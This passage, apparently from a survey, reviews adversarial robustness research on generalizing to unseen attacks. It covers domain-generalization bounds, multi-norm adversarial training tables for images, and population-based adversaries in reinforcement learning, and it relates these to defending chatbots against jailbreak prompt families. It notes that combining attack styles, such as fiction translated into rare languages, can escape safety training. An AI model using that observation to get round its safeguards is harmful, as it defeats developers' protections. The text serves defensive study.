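A new environment can also be a mixture of old ones. If 60% of next month's attacks are fiction prompts and 40% are translated prompts, and each group looks like its training counterpart, the new environment is a weighted average of two old ones. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the training environments. Doing well inside the hull is called interpolation, and doing well outside it is called extrapolation.

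Interpolation adds no difficulty for a fixed model. If a model's error is at most 2% on every training environment, it is also at most 2% on any mixture of them, because the error on a mixture is the weighted average of the errors on its parts. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) notes that the worst mixture for any model is therefore one of the original environments.

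The hull contains only mixtures of the training sets, so it can exclude attacks that combine their styles. For example, if one set contains fiction and the other contains prompts in rare languages, but neither contains stories translated into a rare language, then no mixture of the two contains any. A developer who trained on each style separately therefore has no guarantee against an attacker who combines them.

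To study extrapolation, Rosenfeld and colleagues let the weights on the environments become slightly negative while still summing to 1. If a model has errors of 2% and 10% on two environments, weights of −0.5 and 1.5 give an extrapolated error of 14%. The negative weight exaggerates the difference between the two environments, so it penalizes a model that does well on one and poorly on the other.

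They then turn the problem into a repeated game. In each round, the learner chooses a model, an adversary chooses an environment, and the learner sees the result before choosing again. The measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

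Against mixtures, ordinary training on everything seen so far achieves regret of order log T, and no method can improve on that rate. The regret the adversary can force depends on how strongly the environments pull the model in different directions. The number of environments does not enter the bound directly.

Negative weights make the problem much harder. The losses in this game are convex, or bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, but subtracting one bowl from another can leave a surface with many separate dips. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks against an adversary who responds to the learner's latest model. If the adversary has to fix all its choices in advance, an algorithm can guarantee this, but the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve it in every case unless P equals NP. In that setting, regret over T rounds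 grows at least as fast as √T. If the constant factors are one, regret would be 100 after 10,000 rounds, compared with about 9 for mixtures.

The NP-hardness result describes the worst case, so a particular model may still extrapolate. Developers routinely train large networks on non-convex losses without any guarantee. But the result concerns a mild form of extrapolation, in which every new environment is a combination of known ones, and a new kind of attack may fall outside those combinations.

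Finding invariant features also runs into computational limits. According to *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025), existing general methods rely on explicit or implicit exhaustive search. With just 30 candidate features, there are more than a billion subsets to check.

### Counting calls to an attacker

A developer who cannot describe the possible attacks may still be able to hire or build an attacker. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study a learner that has no description of the allowed changes to an input but can call an attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either returns a change that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists. The theorem concerns the number of these calls, regardless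 of how many types of attack the oracle uses.

The simplest method goes through the training examples and calls the oracle on each. Whenever an attack succeeds, the learner adds it to its data and updates the classifier. It stops after a full pass in which no attack succeeds. To reach a robust error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, this method needs

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{\ell+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)\ \text{examples and}\quad m\cdot \ell\ \text{ calls}$$

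where ℓ is the Littlestone dimension of the set of available classifiers. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time and some available classifier labels them all correctly. If the classifiers are 1,024 cut-off points on a line, the learner can halve the candidates with every mistake, so ℓ is 10. With ε and δ at 0.05 and constants of one, the method needs about 260 examples and 2,600 calls, of which at most ten return a successful attack.

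The bound assumes that some available classifier resists every allowed attack on essentially every example, and that the oracle always finds a successful attack if one exists. The second assumption is unrealistic because developers can only approximate the strongest attack. The Littlestone dimension, ℓ, must also be finite. This is a stricter requirement than a finite VC dimension, which is enough when domains are drawn at random. For example, if a classifier's cut-off point can be any real number, the VC dimension is 1 but ℓ is infinite, and Montasser and colleagues prove that learning through an oracle is then impossible in general. For a language model, ℓ could be in the billions, like the VC dimension, so the formula gives no usable number of calls.

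The bound can also apply to several kinds of attack at once. An oracle for three kinds can call three separate attackers in turn. This triples the work per call, but the maximum number of successful attacks remains ℓ, as long as one available classifier resists all three kinds.

When an attacker is imperfect and misses some attacks that would work, Montasser and colleagues keep a classifier once it has survived enough attacks in a row. In the example with ℓ = 10 and constants set to one, this takes about 1,060 calls. The guarantee covers only future attacks by the same attacker, and only if that attacker does not learn or change. A stronger attacker, or one that searches differently, may succeed far more often, and Montasser and colleagues leave open when resistance to one attacker carries over to another.

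A learner that can keep updating after release gets a much broader guarantee. Any attacker, including one who switches to a new kind of attack, succeeds at most ℓ times in total, provided the learner sees each attack with its correct label and some available classifier resists them all. A company that hosts its own model could approximate this, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

### Another variant or a new kind

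The clearest comparison between more of the same attack and a different one comes from Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*. They study the prediction of a number from several inputs in a linear model, where environments differ by shifts in the inputs. Some shifts go in directions that also occurred in training, and others go in new directions. When the new shifts are large, the lowest worst-case error that any method can guarantee is

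$$\gamma' C^2 + B(\gamma)$$

γ limits the squared size of shifts in familiar directions, and γ′ does the same for new ones. C limits how much of the true relationship the training shifts could have failed to reveal. As γ grows, B(γ) levels off, so even very strong shifts of a familiar kind cause limited harm. But the first term grows with γ′ without limit. If C is 1, a new shift of size 1 adds 1 to the error, and a new shift of size 3 adds 9.

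Kostin and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on gene activity. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from that of three others, training on untreated cells and cells with one of those three genes knocked out. When the test cells had the same knockout, methods designed to withstand shifts seen in training did best. When the test included knockouts of the other genes, these methods did worse than ordinary regression. Protection against shifts seen in training therefore did not extend to new ones, although gene activity is very different from jailbreaks.

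This suggests that a developer who already trains on fiction prompts would gain more from a new kind of attack than from stronger fiction prompts. According to the invariance results, more fiction can still help if it weakens the link between stories and harm. A batch of harmless stories does this, but another 500 fiction prompts with the same link do not. The best addition changes whatever the existing attacks have in common. If every simulated attack so far has been a long prompt, a new kind that also uses long prompts can fail to help, because length still looks like an invariant sign of harm.

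A fiction-based attack that resembles existing ones adds almost nothing to the convex hull of the training attacks, which is the set of all their mixtures. A new kind of attack extends the hull, and so does a combination of two known kinds, which is often easier to produce than an entirely new kind.

The oracle results suggest that further calls to the fiction attacker are useful as long as it still finds prompts that work, because only successful attacks change the classifier. New kinds of attacker can wait until it stops finding them. At that point, the developer has a guarantee against the fiction attacker only, and needs a different one to learn about the remaining weaknesses.

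Adding new kinds of attack to training can also do harm if the developer insists on features that work against all of them. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that the set of usable features shrinks as the number of domains grows, which can discard information shared by only some domains. The model would have to ignore a warning sign that identifies nine kinds of attack but not the tenth, which could weaken its resistance to those nine.

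## Image classifiers trained on several kinds of perturbation

Image classifiers are the easiest models in which to study what a new kind of attack adds to training, because the kinds of attack on them have exact definitions. A picture is a list of numbers, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1, and the simplest attacks add a small change to them. An L∞ attack may change every number, but none by more than a limit ε. An L2 attack keeps the square root of the sum of the squared changes within ε. An L1 attack keeps the sum of the absolute changes within ε, so it can change a few numbers by a large amount.

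At the limits researchers use, the changes allowed under one of these attacks usually don't include all those allowed under another. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing them all by 0.03 respects an L∞ limit of 0.03 but has an L1 size of about 92. Changing twelve of them from 0 to 1 has an L1 size of 12 but exceeds the L∞ limit more than thirtyfold.

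All but one of the papers below date from 2019 to 2022, so their accuracy figures are old, and newer networks may do better. The comparisons between training methods are still informative because most of them use the same images and network and vary only the attacks.

### Trained on one kind, tested on others

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-UA, a set of six attacks that developers are meant to use only for testing. Four were new. JPEG alters the picture in the file format's frequency space, Fog and Snow add simulated weather, and Gabor overlays a noise texture. In each case, the attacker searches for the distortion, such as a pattern of fog or snowflakes, that misleads the network most. The other two are an L1 attack and Elastic, which warps the picture.

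An attack can look harmless merely because the tester chose a low limit. One network trained on L2 attacks seemed to resist small warps but failed against large ones. Kang and colleagues therefore ran each attack A at six sizes and compared the results with the best accuracy that training on A itself achieves:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy under } A \text{ at size } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy at } \varepsilon_k \text{ after training on } A}$$

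A network that scores 50 against Snow keeps half the accuracy it could have had if its developer had known about Snow.

On 100 classes of photographs, an ordinary network averaged 14.0 over the six attacks. The best network trained on L∞ attacks averaged 42.3. The best one trained on L2 attacks averaged 50.7 but lost about ten points of accuracy on unaltered pictures. L2 training helped substantially against every attack except Fog. But for each attack, the best network trained on it scored above 80, so training on L∞ or L2 attacks alone left a large gap.

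Making that adversary stronger reduced resistance to the unseen attacks. When Kang and colleagues raised the L∞ limit in training from 4 to 32 steps on the usual 255-step scale, the score against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1. The average over the six unseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8, a decline that a developer testing only with L∞ attacks would have missed.

Adding L∞ as a second adversary to L2 training doubled the computation but raised the average only from 50.7 to 50.9. The network trained on L2 alone already scored 79.6 against L∞ attacks, which left little for L∞ training to improve.

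Training on other pairs of attacks gave worse results than training on one attack alone. At the largest size tested, a network trained only on L1 attacks scored 87 against L1 and 59 against L∞. Training on both at the same sizes gave scores of 62 and 44. The L1-trained network was better against both attacks, so a better solution existed than the one joint training produced.

### When two kinds conflict

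Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that in a simple artificial task, no classifier can resist both of two kinds of perturbation better than guessing. They call such perturbations mutually exclusive.

The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature, x₀, equals y most of the time. Each of d weak features equals yη plus noise of variance 1, where η is tiny. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a classifier that adds up the weak features is right 97.7% of the time.

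An L∞ attacker with a limit of 2η = 0.04 can shift every weak feature against the label, which reverses their average and cuts this classifier's accuracy to 2.3%, but it can change x₀ by at most 0.04. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn x₀ from +1 into −1, but it can move the sum of the weak features by at most 2, when the typical size of that sum is 200.

Using both kinds of feature cannot help the classifier. Suppose the true label is +1 and the L∞ attacker reverses the weak features. The classifier then receives an x₀ that usually indicates +1 and weak features that indicate −1. It receives the same distribution of inputs if the true label is −1 and the L1 attacker flips x₀. Any output is wrong in one of the two cases, so the classifier's error averaged over both attackers is at least one half.

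Dwork and colleagues' theorem assumes that some available hypothesis does well on every domain. This task violates that assumption, so no number of training adversaries would be enough. Tramèr and Boneh prove nearly the same result for L∞ attacks and small rotations and shifts of the image.

Results are better on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on L∞ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy under them, and one trained only on L1 attacks kept 66.2%. A single network that matched both would correctly classify at most 66.2% of pictures under the worse of the two attacks. Training on whichever attack hurt more for each picture achieved 61.1%, compared with 16.4% for the network trained only on L∞. Adding the second attack therefore improved accuracy greatly, though the conflict between the two kept it about five points below the 66.2% limit.

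A network trained on two kinds of perturbation can still fail against an attacker who combines them, as the convex hull argument suggested. When Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker split one budget between L∞ noise and a rotation or shift, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Blending L∞ with L1 noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

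### Three norms that amount to two

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained classifiers on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together and suspected that the usual methods of combining them missed much of the possible gain in robustness. The usual methods run a separate search for each kind of attack, then train on the worst result or on all three. Their method, multi steepest descent, runs a single search that tries a move of each kind at every step and keeps the one that raises the loss most, so one search can combine different kinds of move.

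The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with perturbations limited to 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. The last column counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

| Training attacks | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| L2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| L1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
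| Worst of three | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| All three, averaged | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

The last three rows use the same three adversaries, yet the results range from 34.9% to 47.0%. On MNIST, multi steepest descent reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for the next best method. How the developer searches for perturbations can therefore matter as much as whether training includes another kind.

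The L1-only row shows that training can make a network look resistant when it isn't. That network kept 69.1% accuracy against an L1 attack that follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, but only 7.9% once Maini and colleagues added attacks that don't use gradients. Tramèr and Boneh traced a similar failure on MNIST to networks that learn to ignore pixel values below a threshold. The loss is flat below the threshold, so the gradient gives an attack no direction to search in, although a larger step would succeed.

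Maini and colleagues also removed the L2 adversary from training on MNIST. Accuracy fell by two points against L2 attacks and by one point against each of the other two types. They measured this only with gradient attacks, which overstate robustness on MNIST, but there is reason to expect a small loss anyway.

Consider a linear classifier with weights w. The most that each attacker can move its score is

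$$\varepsilon_\infty\sum_i|w_i|,\qquad \varepsilon_1\max_i|w_i|,\qquad \varepsilon_2\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

for L∞, L1 and L2 respectively. The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest weight times the sum of all weights, taken in absolute value. It follows that the L2 attacker can never beat the better of the other two if

$$\varepsilon_2\le\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty}$$

With the CIFAR-10 limits, the right-hand side is √(12 × 0.03) = 0.6, which is above the L2 limit of 0.5. On MNIST, the L1 and L∞ limits are 10 and 0.3, so the right-hand side is 1.73, and the L2 limit of 2.0 is slightly too large for the rule to apply. Neural networks are only roughly linear close to a given picture, but the table agrees with the calculation, since L2 attacks do the least damage to the networks trained on all three norms.

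By this criterion, only two of the three adversaries that the CIFAR-10 networks faced mattered. If the L1 limit were 3 instead of 12, the right-hand side would be 0.3 and the L2 adversary would matter too, so the number of distinct adversaries depends on their budgets as well as their kinds.

### A bound that depends on how much features vary

A developer with only one simulated adversary can try to make the network react less to it. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) derived such a method from a bound on the harm a stronger attacker can do.

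They describe an attacker by the set N(x) of images it can make from an image x. Training simulates a source attacker S, and the network later meets a target attacker T. The attack is foreseen if S can do everything T can, and unforeseen if T is strictly stronger, meaning it can do everything S can and more. Under this definition, a tester must let an unforeseen attacker use the training attack as well as the new one.

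The network splits into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g. The variation of h under N is the average, over pictures, of the largest distance between the features of any two altered versions:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

Let L_S and L_T be the network's average losses under the worst attacks from S and T. The bound is

$$L_T-L_S\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

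where ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the network's output and σ how fast g can change with the features. The proof is short. Because T contains S, the worst picture from S and the worst picture from T both belong to T(x). Their features can differ by no more than the variation, and ρ and σ convert that difference into a difference in loss.

The developer does not know the unseen attack T, and so cannot measure V(h,T), the variation under it. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that there is an expansion function s, increasing from s(0) = 0, such that V(h,T) ≤ s(V(h,S)) for every available feature extractor h. For example, if h is linear, S is an L2 attack of size 0.5 and T is an L2 attack of size 1, the variation under T is twice the variation under S, so s(v) = 2v. Lowering the variation under the known attack S therefore lowers the bound on the variation under T.

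An expansion function need not exist. If S cannot change the picture, the variation under S is zero for every network and gives no information about T. More generally, a network could vary little in the directions covered by S and a lot in those covered only by T. For linear extractors, Dai and colleagues rule this out by limiting how much more sensitive h can be in one direction than in another. They prove that a linear expansion function then exists from any of these norm-limited attacks to its union with another. For neural networks they have only measurements, taken across 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks, in which a straight line with a fairly small slope was enough to bound the variation under larger or additional L∞ and L2 attacks.

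The training method adds the variation to the usual loss:

$$\min_{g,h}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L\big(g(h(x')),y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\right]$$

A larger λ favours features that change little under attack. In the main experiments, h was the whole network up to its logits, the scores it computes for each class before predicting one.

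With L2 attacks as the source on CIFAR-10, the added term raised accuracy against StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly, from 0.8% to 34.4%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 88.5% to 85.2%. With L∞ as the source, accuracy under the worst of all the tested attacks rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by ten percentage points. In the same comparison on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, worst-case accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 3.5%.

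So a developer can improve resistance to unseen attacks without simulating any new adversary, though a network that fails on seven of every eight pictures is far from safe. Dai and colleagues warn that the bound can be loose and may poorly predict the loss under unforeseen attacks.

### One broad set of attacks

A developer can try to define one set of perturbations that contains the narrower kinds, instead of listing them separately. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, allowed any change that people would barely notice. They approximated how noticeable a change was by running the original and changed pictures through a neural network and measuring the distance between the activations. This distance had a correlation of 0.94 with people's judgements in a study where they saw two pictures for a second each and judged whether they differed. Perceptual adversarial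 training searches for the most damaging picture within a fixed distance of the original.

The CIFAR-10 results cover four narrow attacks: L∞, L2, StAdv and a recolouring attack. The models in the first three rows of the table were trained on all four, and those in the last two rows on none of them. The perceptual versions measure distance with either the network being trained or a separate one, AlexNet.

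| Training | No attack | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four at random | 85.2 | 0.7 |
| All four, averaged | 86.8 | 14.7 |
| Worst of four | 84.0 | 21.4 |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4 | 21.9 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 27.8 |

Training against one broad adversary worked about as well as training against four narrow ones, with similar accuracy on unaltered images and a quarter of the training time. The AlexNet version was more accurate under attack but lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. On a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, perceptual training reached 32.5% accuracy against five attacks it had not trained on, compared with 12.3% for L2 training.

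How unseen these attacks were is debatable. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly every picture vulnerable to L2 or StAdv attacks was also vulnerable to their perceptual attack, while the pictures vulnerable to L2 and those vulnerable to StAdv overlapped only partly. Under the 2022 definition, L2 and StAdv attacks would count as largely foreseen, because the set of perceptual attacks nearly contains them. That set does not contain a sticker that people would notice at once.

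A broad set of perturbations is also hard to defend against. The strongest perceptual attack reduced the best CIFAR-10 network to 9.8% accuracy and the best network on the larger photographs to 2.4%. Against L∞ attacks, the AlexNet version was 28.7% accurate, compared with 49.0% for a network trained only on L∞ attacks.

The perceptual distance may not be the main reason for the gain. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, replaced it with plain L2 size and dropped the fixed limit, so the attacker maximizes the loss minus a penalty proportional to the size of the change. This attacker makes large changes to pictures that the network classifies confidently and almost none to those it already gets wrong. Average accuracy against unseen attacks on CIFAR-10 was 5.9 points higher than with earlier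 methods, including perceptual training. Improving how the attacker searches within a familiar kind of perturbation can therefore compete with defining the attack more broadly.

In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) used an image generator to produce varied perturbations. Their attack adjusts the generator's internal settings, some of which control fine detail and others pose, colour or layout. They report that training on the resulting images improved resistance to unseen recolouring, warping and added noise and, unlike most adversarial training, also improved accuracy on unaltered pictures.

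### Adding attacks one after another

Developers usually learn of attacks one at a time, often after release. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies a defender who starts with one known attack and updates the network whenever another appears. During a grace period after each discovery, a higher loss is tolerable. After that, the loss under the worst known attack on each picture must fall below a stricter limit.

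Retraining from scratch on every known attack is slow, so the defender fine-tunes the existing network for ten passes through the data instead of the original hundred. Fine-tuning only on the newest attack makes the network lose some of its resistance to the old ones. Including old attacks in the fine-tuning reduces this loss. For instance, the defender can sample each attack with a probability proportional to the network's current error on it.

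Dai and colleagues also extended the earlier bound to two attacks of which neither contains the other. For attack sets C₁ and C₂ and a network h that outputs logits, the difference in loss satisfies

$$L_1-L_2\le M\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\right)+D$$

M bounds how fast the loss changes with the logits, and D accounts for the sampling error from using n pictures. For error rates measured on 10,000 pictures, D is about 0.014 at 95% confidence. If neither attack moves the logits far from their values on the original picture, the two losses must be close. The defender can penalize such movement only for attacks it already knows, so it cannot control the term for a new attack before that attack appears.

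This penalty raised accuracy under the worst of L2, StAdv and recolouring attacks by 5.48 percentage points compared with the same sequence of updates without it. In tests of more than 100 combinations drawn from twelve attack types, applying it during fine-tuning added up to 7.85 points. A version that needs less computation, which measures movement under random noise, helped in initial training but could not replace the full penalty during fine-tuning.

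Even twelve types are a small, non-random sample, so the experiments don't establish how many kinds are enough in general. One network can resist several kinds with little loss of accuracy when they lie close together or a broad set contains them, but it loses accuracy when they conflict. For images, a developer can often work out which case applies from the limits on each attack. Jailbreak prompts have no agreed measure of distance, so the developer has to train and test a model to find out.

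## Populations of learned opponents in reinforcement learning and games

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a Go program, by letting it act and rewarding good results. The agent's policy is the rule that picks its next action, and a rollout is one run of the task from start to finish. The attacker can be a second neural network that learns its own attacks, whereas in the image experiments a person chose each kind of attack. An adversary that gains whatever reward the agent loses can learn to cause failures that nobody has described in advance. But training against only one such adversary can leave the agent easy to beat.

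### A robot that can predict the wind

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary pushes it with wind from the north or south. If the adversary always blows from the north at a given point, the robot learns to push back there with exactly the right force. It keeps pushing the same way when the wind stops or comes from the south, and may fall over.

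Making the adversary random helps little if it draws a new force from a bell curve at every step. Forces from a narrow curve are almost as predictable as a constant force, and those from a wide curve cancel out over time. Either way, the robot never faces a strong, steady force whose direction it cannot predict.

Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train the agent against n adversaries that start from different random weights. Each rollout uses one of them, picked at random. The adversary adds its own action to the agent's at every step, with at most a quarter of the agent's maximum force. The objective is

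$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(\theta,\phi_i)$$

where θ stands for the agent's weights, φᵢ for those of adversary i, and R for the agent's expected total reward against that adversary. After each batch of rollouts, the agent's weights change to raise its reward, and each adversary's weights change to lower it, using only the rollouts in which that adversary took part.

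If the robot learns to cancel a north wind, an adversary that blows from the south becomes more effective. The objective does not reward the adversaries for being different, so their variety comes from the random starting weights and the randomness of training. The robot has no memory, so it cannot identify its current adversary and needs one way of walking that copes with them all.

### The swap test

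To test this, Vinitsky and colleagues repeated the training from different random starts and tested each agent against the adversaries from the other runs. Agents trained against one adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from any other run. Agents trained against three adversaries generally held up against adversaries from any run.

The swapped adversaries were unseen only in the weakest sense, since they had the same powers and training method as the original ones. Agents trained against a single adversary failed even this easy test, although the problem was not visible in their reward at the end of training.

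The other agents' success is harder to interpret. Groups of three may have produced weaker adversaries, though these agents also did better in separate tests with altered physics. Each score is also an average over the three adversaries from a run, so an agent could score well and still lose to one of them. None of the swapped adversaries had trained against the agent it faced.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compares six defences against 432 configurations of one learned attack and finds that configurations that beat one defence often fail against others. The paper therefore tests each agent against 1,296 attackers of this type, three for each configuration.

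### How many opponents are worth training

The tests with altered physics used three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction of different body parts in eight combinations that did not appear in training. The table gives the average reward over ten training runs.

| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
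|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Using three adversaries instead of one raised the reward by 75% on Hopper, 7% on Half-Cheetah and only 2% on Ant, where five adversaries did no better than one. The adversaries could only push the robots and could not change friction, so some resistance carried over to a different kind of disturbance.

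Vinitsky and colleagues predicted diminishing returns from adding adversaries because they held total experience fixed. With eleven adversaries, each takes part in only about 9% of the rollouts, and the agent may learn to exploit opponents that have barely trained. On Hopper, the test reward rose up to three adversaries and then roughly declined up to eleven, the most that fit in memory. This agrees with the prediction but does not establish the cause, as Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge. Extra adversaries might also have stopped helping because the agent had no new weaknesses for them to find.

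Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, gave every opponent as many training steps as the agent instead of using a shared budget. They also used a stricter test, training new attackers against each finished agent for up to twice as many steps as the agent had trained.

One of the two games was Laser Tag, in which players on a grid try to hit each other with a beam. A new attacker learned to beat agents trained only by self-play (against themselves) after training, on average, for less than 60% as long as they had. Attackers needed more steps to beat agents trained against a population of 20 to 80 opponents, and the number of steps generally rose with the size of the population, though the results were noisy.

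In the other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to infer it. Training against more than two opponents brought no significant improvement. Dividing the training budget among many opponents therefore cannot be the only reason for diminishing returns. Czempin and Gleave suggest that games between two players allow a wider range of strategies than small pushes on a robot, which would make larger populations worthwhile. But training with 80 opponents takes 81 times as much computation as self-play.

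Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, prove that if every adversary could find the most damaging strategy in its range, adding more adversaries would not change the worst-case optimum, so one would be enough. In practice, an adversary's training often gets stuck on a mediocre attack, and several adversaries with different starting points are more likely to find a strong one.

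For a fixed agent, Dong and colleagues also consider adversaries drawn at random. If a share p of all possible adversaries is nearly as damaging as the worst one, the number m needed to include at least one of them with probability 1 − δ is

$$m\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With δ = 5%, this is 299 adversaries for p = 1% and 29 for p = 10%. But training then changes the agent, so a different set of adversaries may become the most damaging.

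Dong and colleagues also argue that a set of sufficiently different adversaries can be small, growing only in proportion to the precision required. But their theorem gives a minimum size for the set, which could be much larger. For example, adversaries that differ in six independent ways, with ten settings each, have a million possible combinations.

Dong and colleagues' training method averages over only the k most damaging adversaries, while Vinitsky and colleagues average over all of them. This keeps good results against weak opponents from hiding a failure against a strong one, and Dong and colleagues report that it produced more robust agents.

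### Ranges set by a designer

Domain randomization needs no opponent. A designer sets a range for each property of the environment that might vary, and every training rollout uses values drawn at random from those ranges. Vinitsky and colleagues varied friction and the mass of the robot's torso. In the table, this method gives the highest reward on Hopper and Ant, but on Half-Cheetah its reward is 35% lower than that of training with no disturbance.

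The Half-Cheetah agent had learned to run well on slippery ground but did much worse elsewhere. When Vinitsky and colleagues scaled friction by 0.5 to 1.5 instead of 0.1 to 0.9, domain randomization became the most robust method on this robot.

Part of the explanation may be that the method maximizes average reward, which allows an agent to perform poorly in some conditions, as in the counterexample to pooled training. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because training also failed to find a policy with a much higher average. Even over the original training range, the agent averaged only 3,864, compared with 6,323 for an agent trained against five adversaries.

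### How many levels an agent needs

Video games with automatically generated levels let researchers measure more directly how many training environments an agent needs. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a game in which a character must pass obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, always for 256 million steps, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table shows the percentage of levels agents completed, for a small network and a larger one.

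| Training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the larger network completed nearly all of them but failed on a third of the new ones. When the number of training levels rose 32-fold, from 500 to 16,000, the gap between its score on new levels and the score with unlimited training levels shrank about 35-fold, from 18.0 points to 0.5. That is close to the inverse proportion in Dwork and colleagues' bounds. The small network's gap shrank only eightfold, so the number of levels needed depends on the learner as well as the game.

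The number of training environments needed also varies between games in ways that are hard to predict. In a simple maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes completed 87.5% of new ones, and they needed about 128,000 to do as well on new mazes as on familiar ones. They may have needed so many because they could see only a small area around them and had to rely on memory.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the measurements to a set of 16 games called Procgen. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In a separate experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and had to start again after each failure. They became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost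 nothing of general use.

Developers can partly make up for a shortage of training levels. For an agent trained on 500 CoinRun levels, replacing some of its actions with random ones improved its results on new levels more than standard methods against overfitting, such as penalizing large weights.

These counts come from an easy case. One generator produces all the levels of a game, so they correspond to instances within an attack family, like the chatbot's 200 fiction prompts. Unlike a learned opponent, a level also does not adapt to the agent's weaknesses.

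### Why old opponents should stay

Training against opponents that adapt can also lead to cycling, where the agent repeatedly moves through the same strategies. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by answering only its opponent's latest strategy. The opponent plays rock, so the agent learns to play paper. The opponent switches to scissors and the agent to rock, and then the opponent switches to paper and the agent to scissors. The agent now beats its latest opponent but would lose to the first one, which played rock. This can continue indefinitely while the agent appears to improve in every round.

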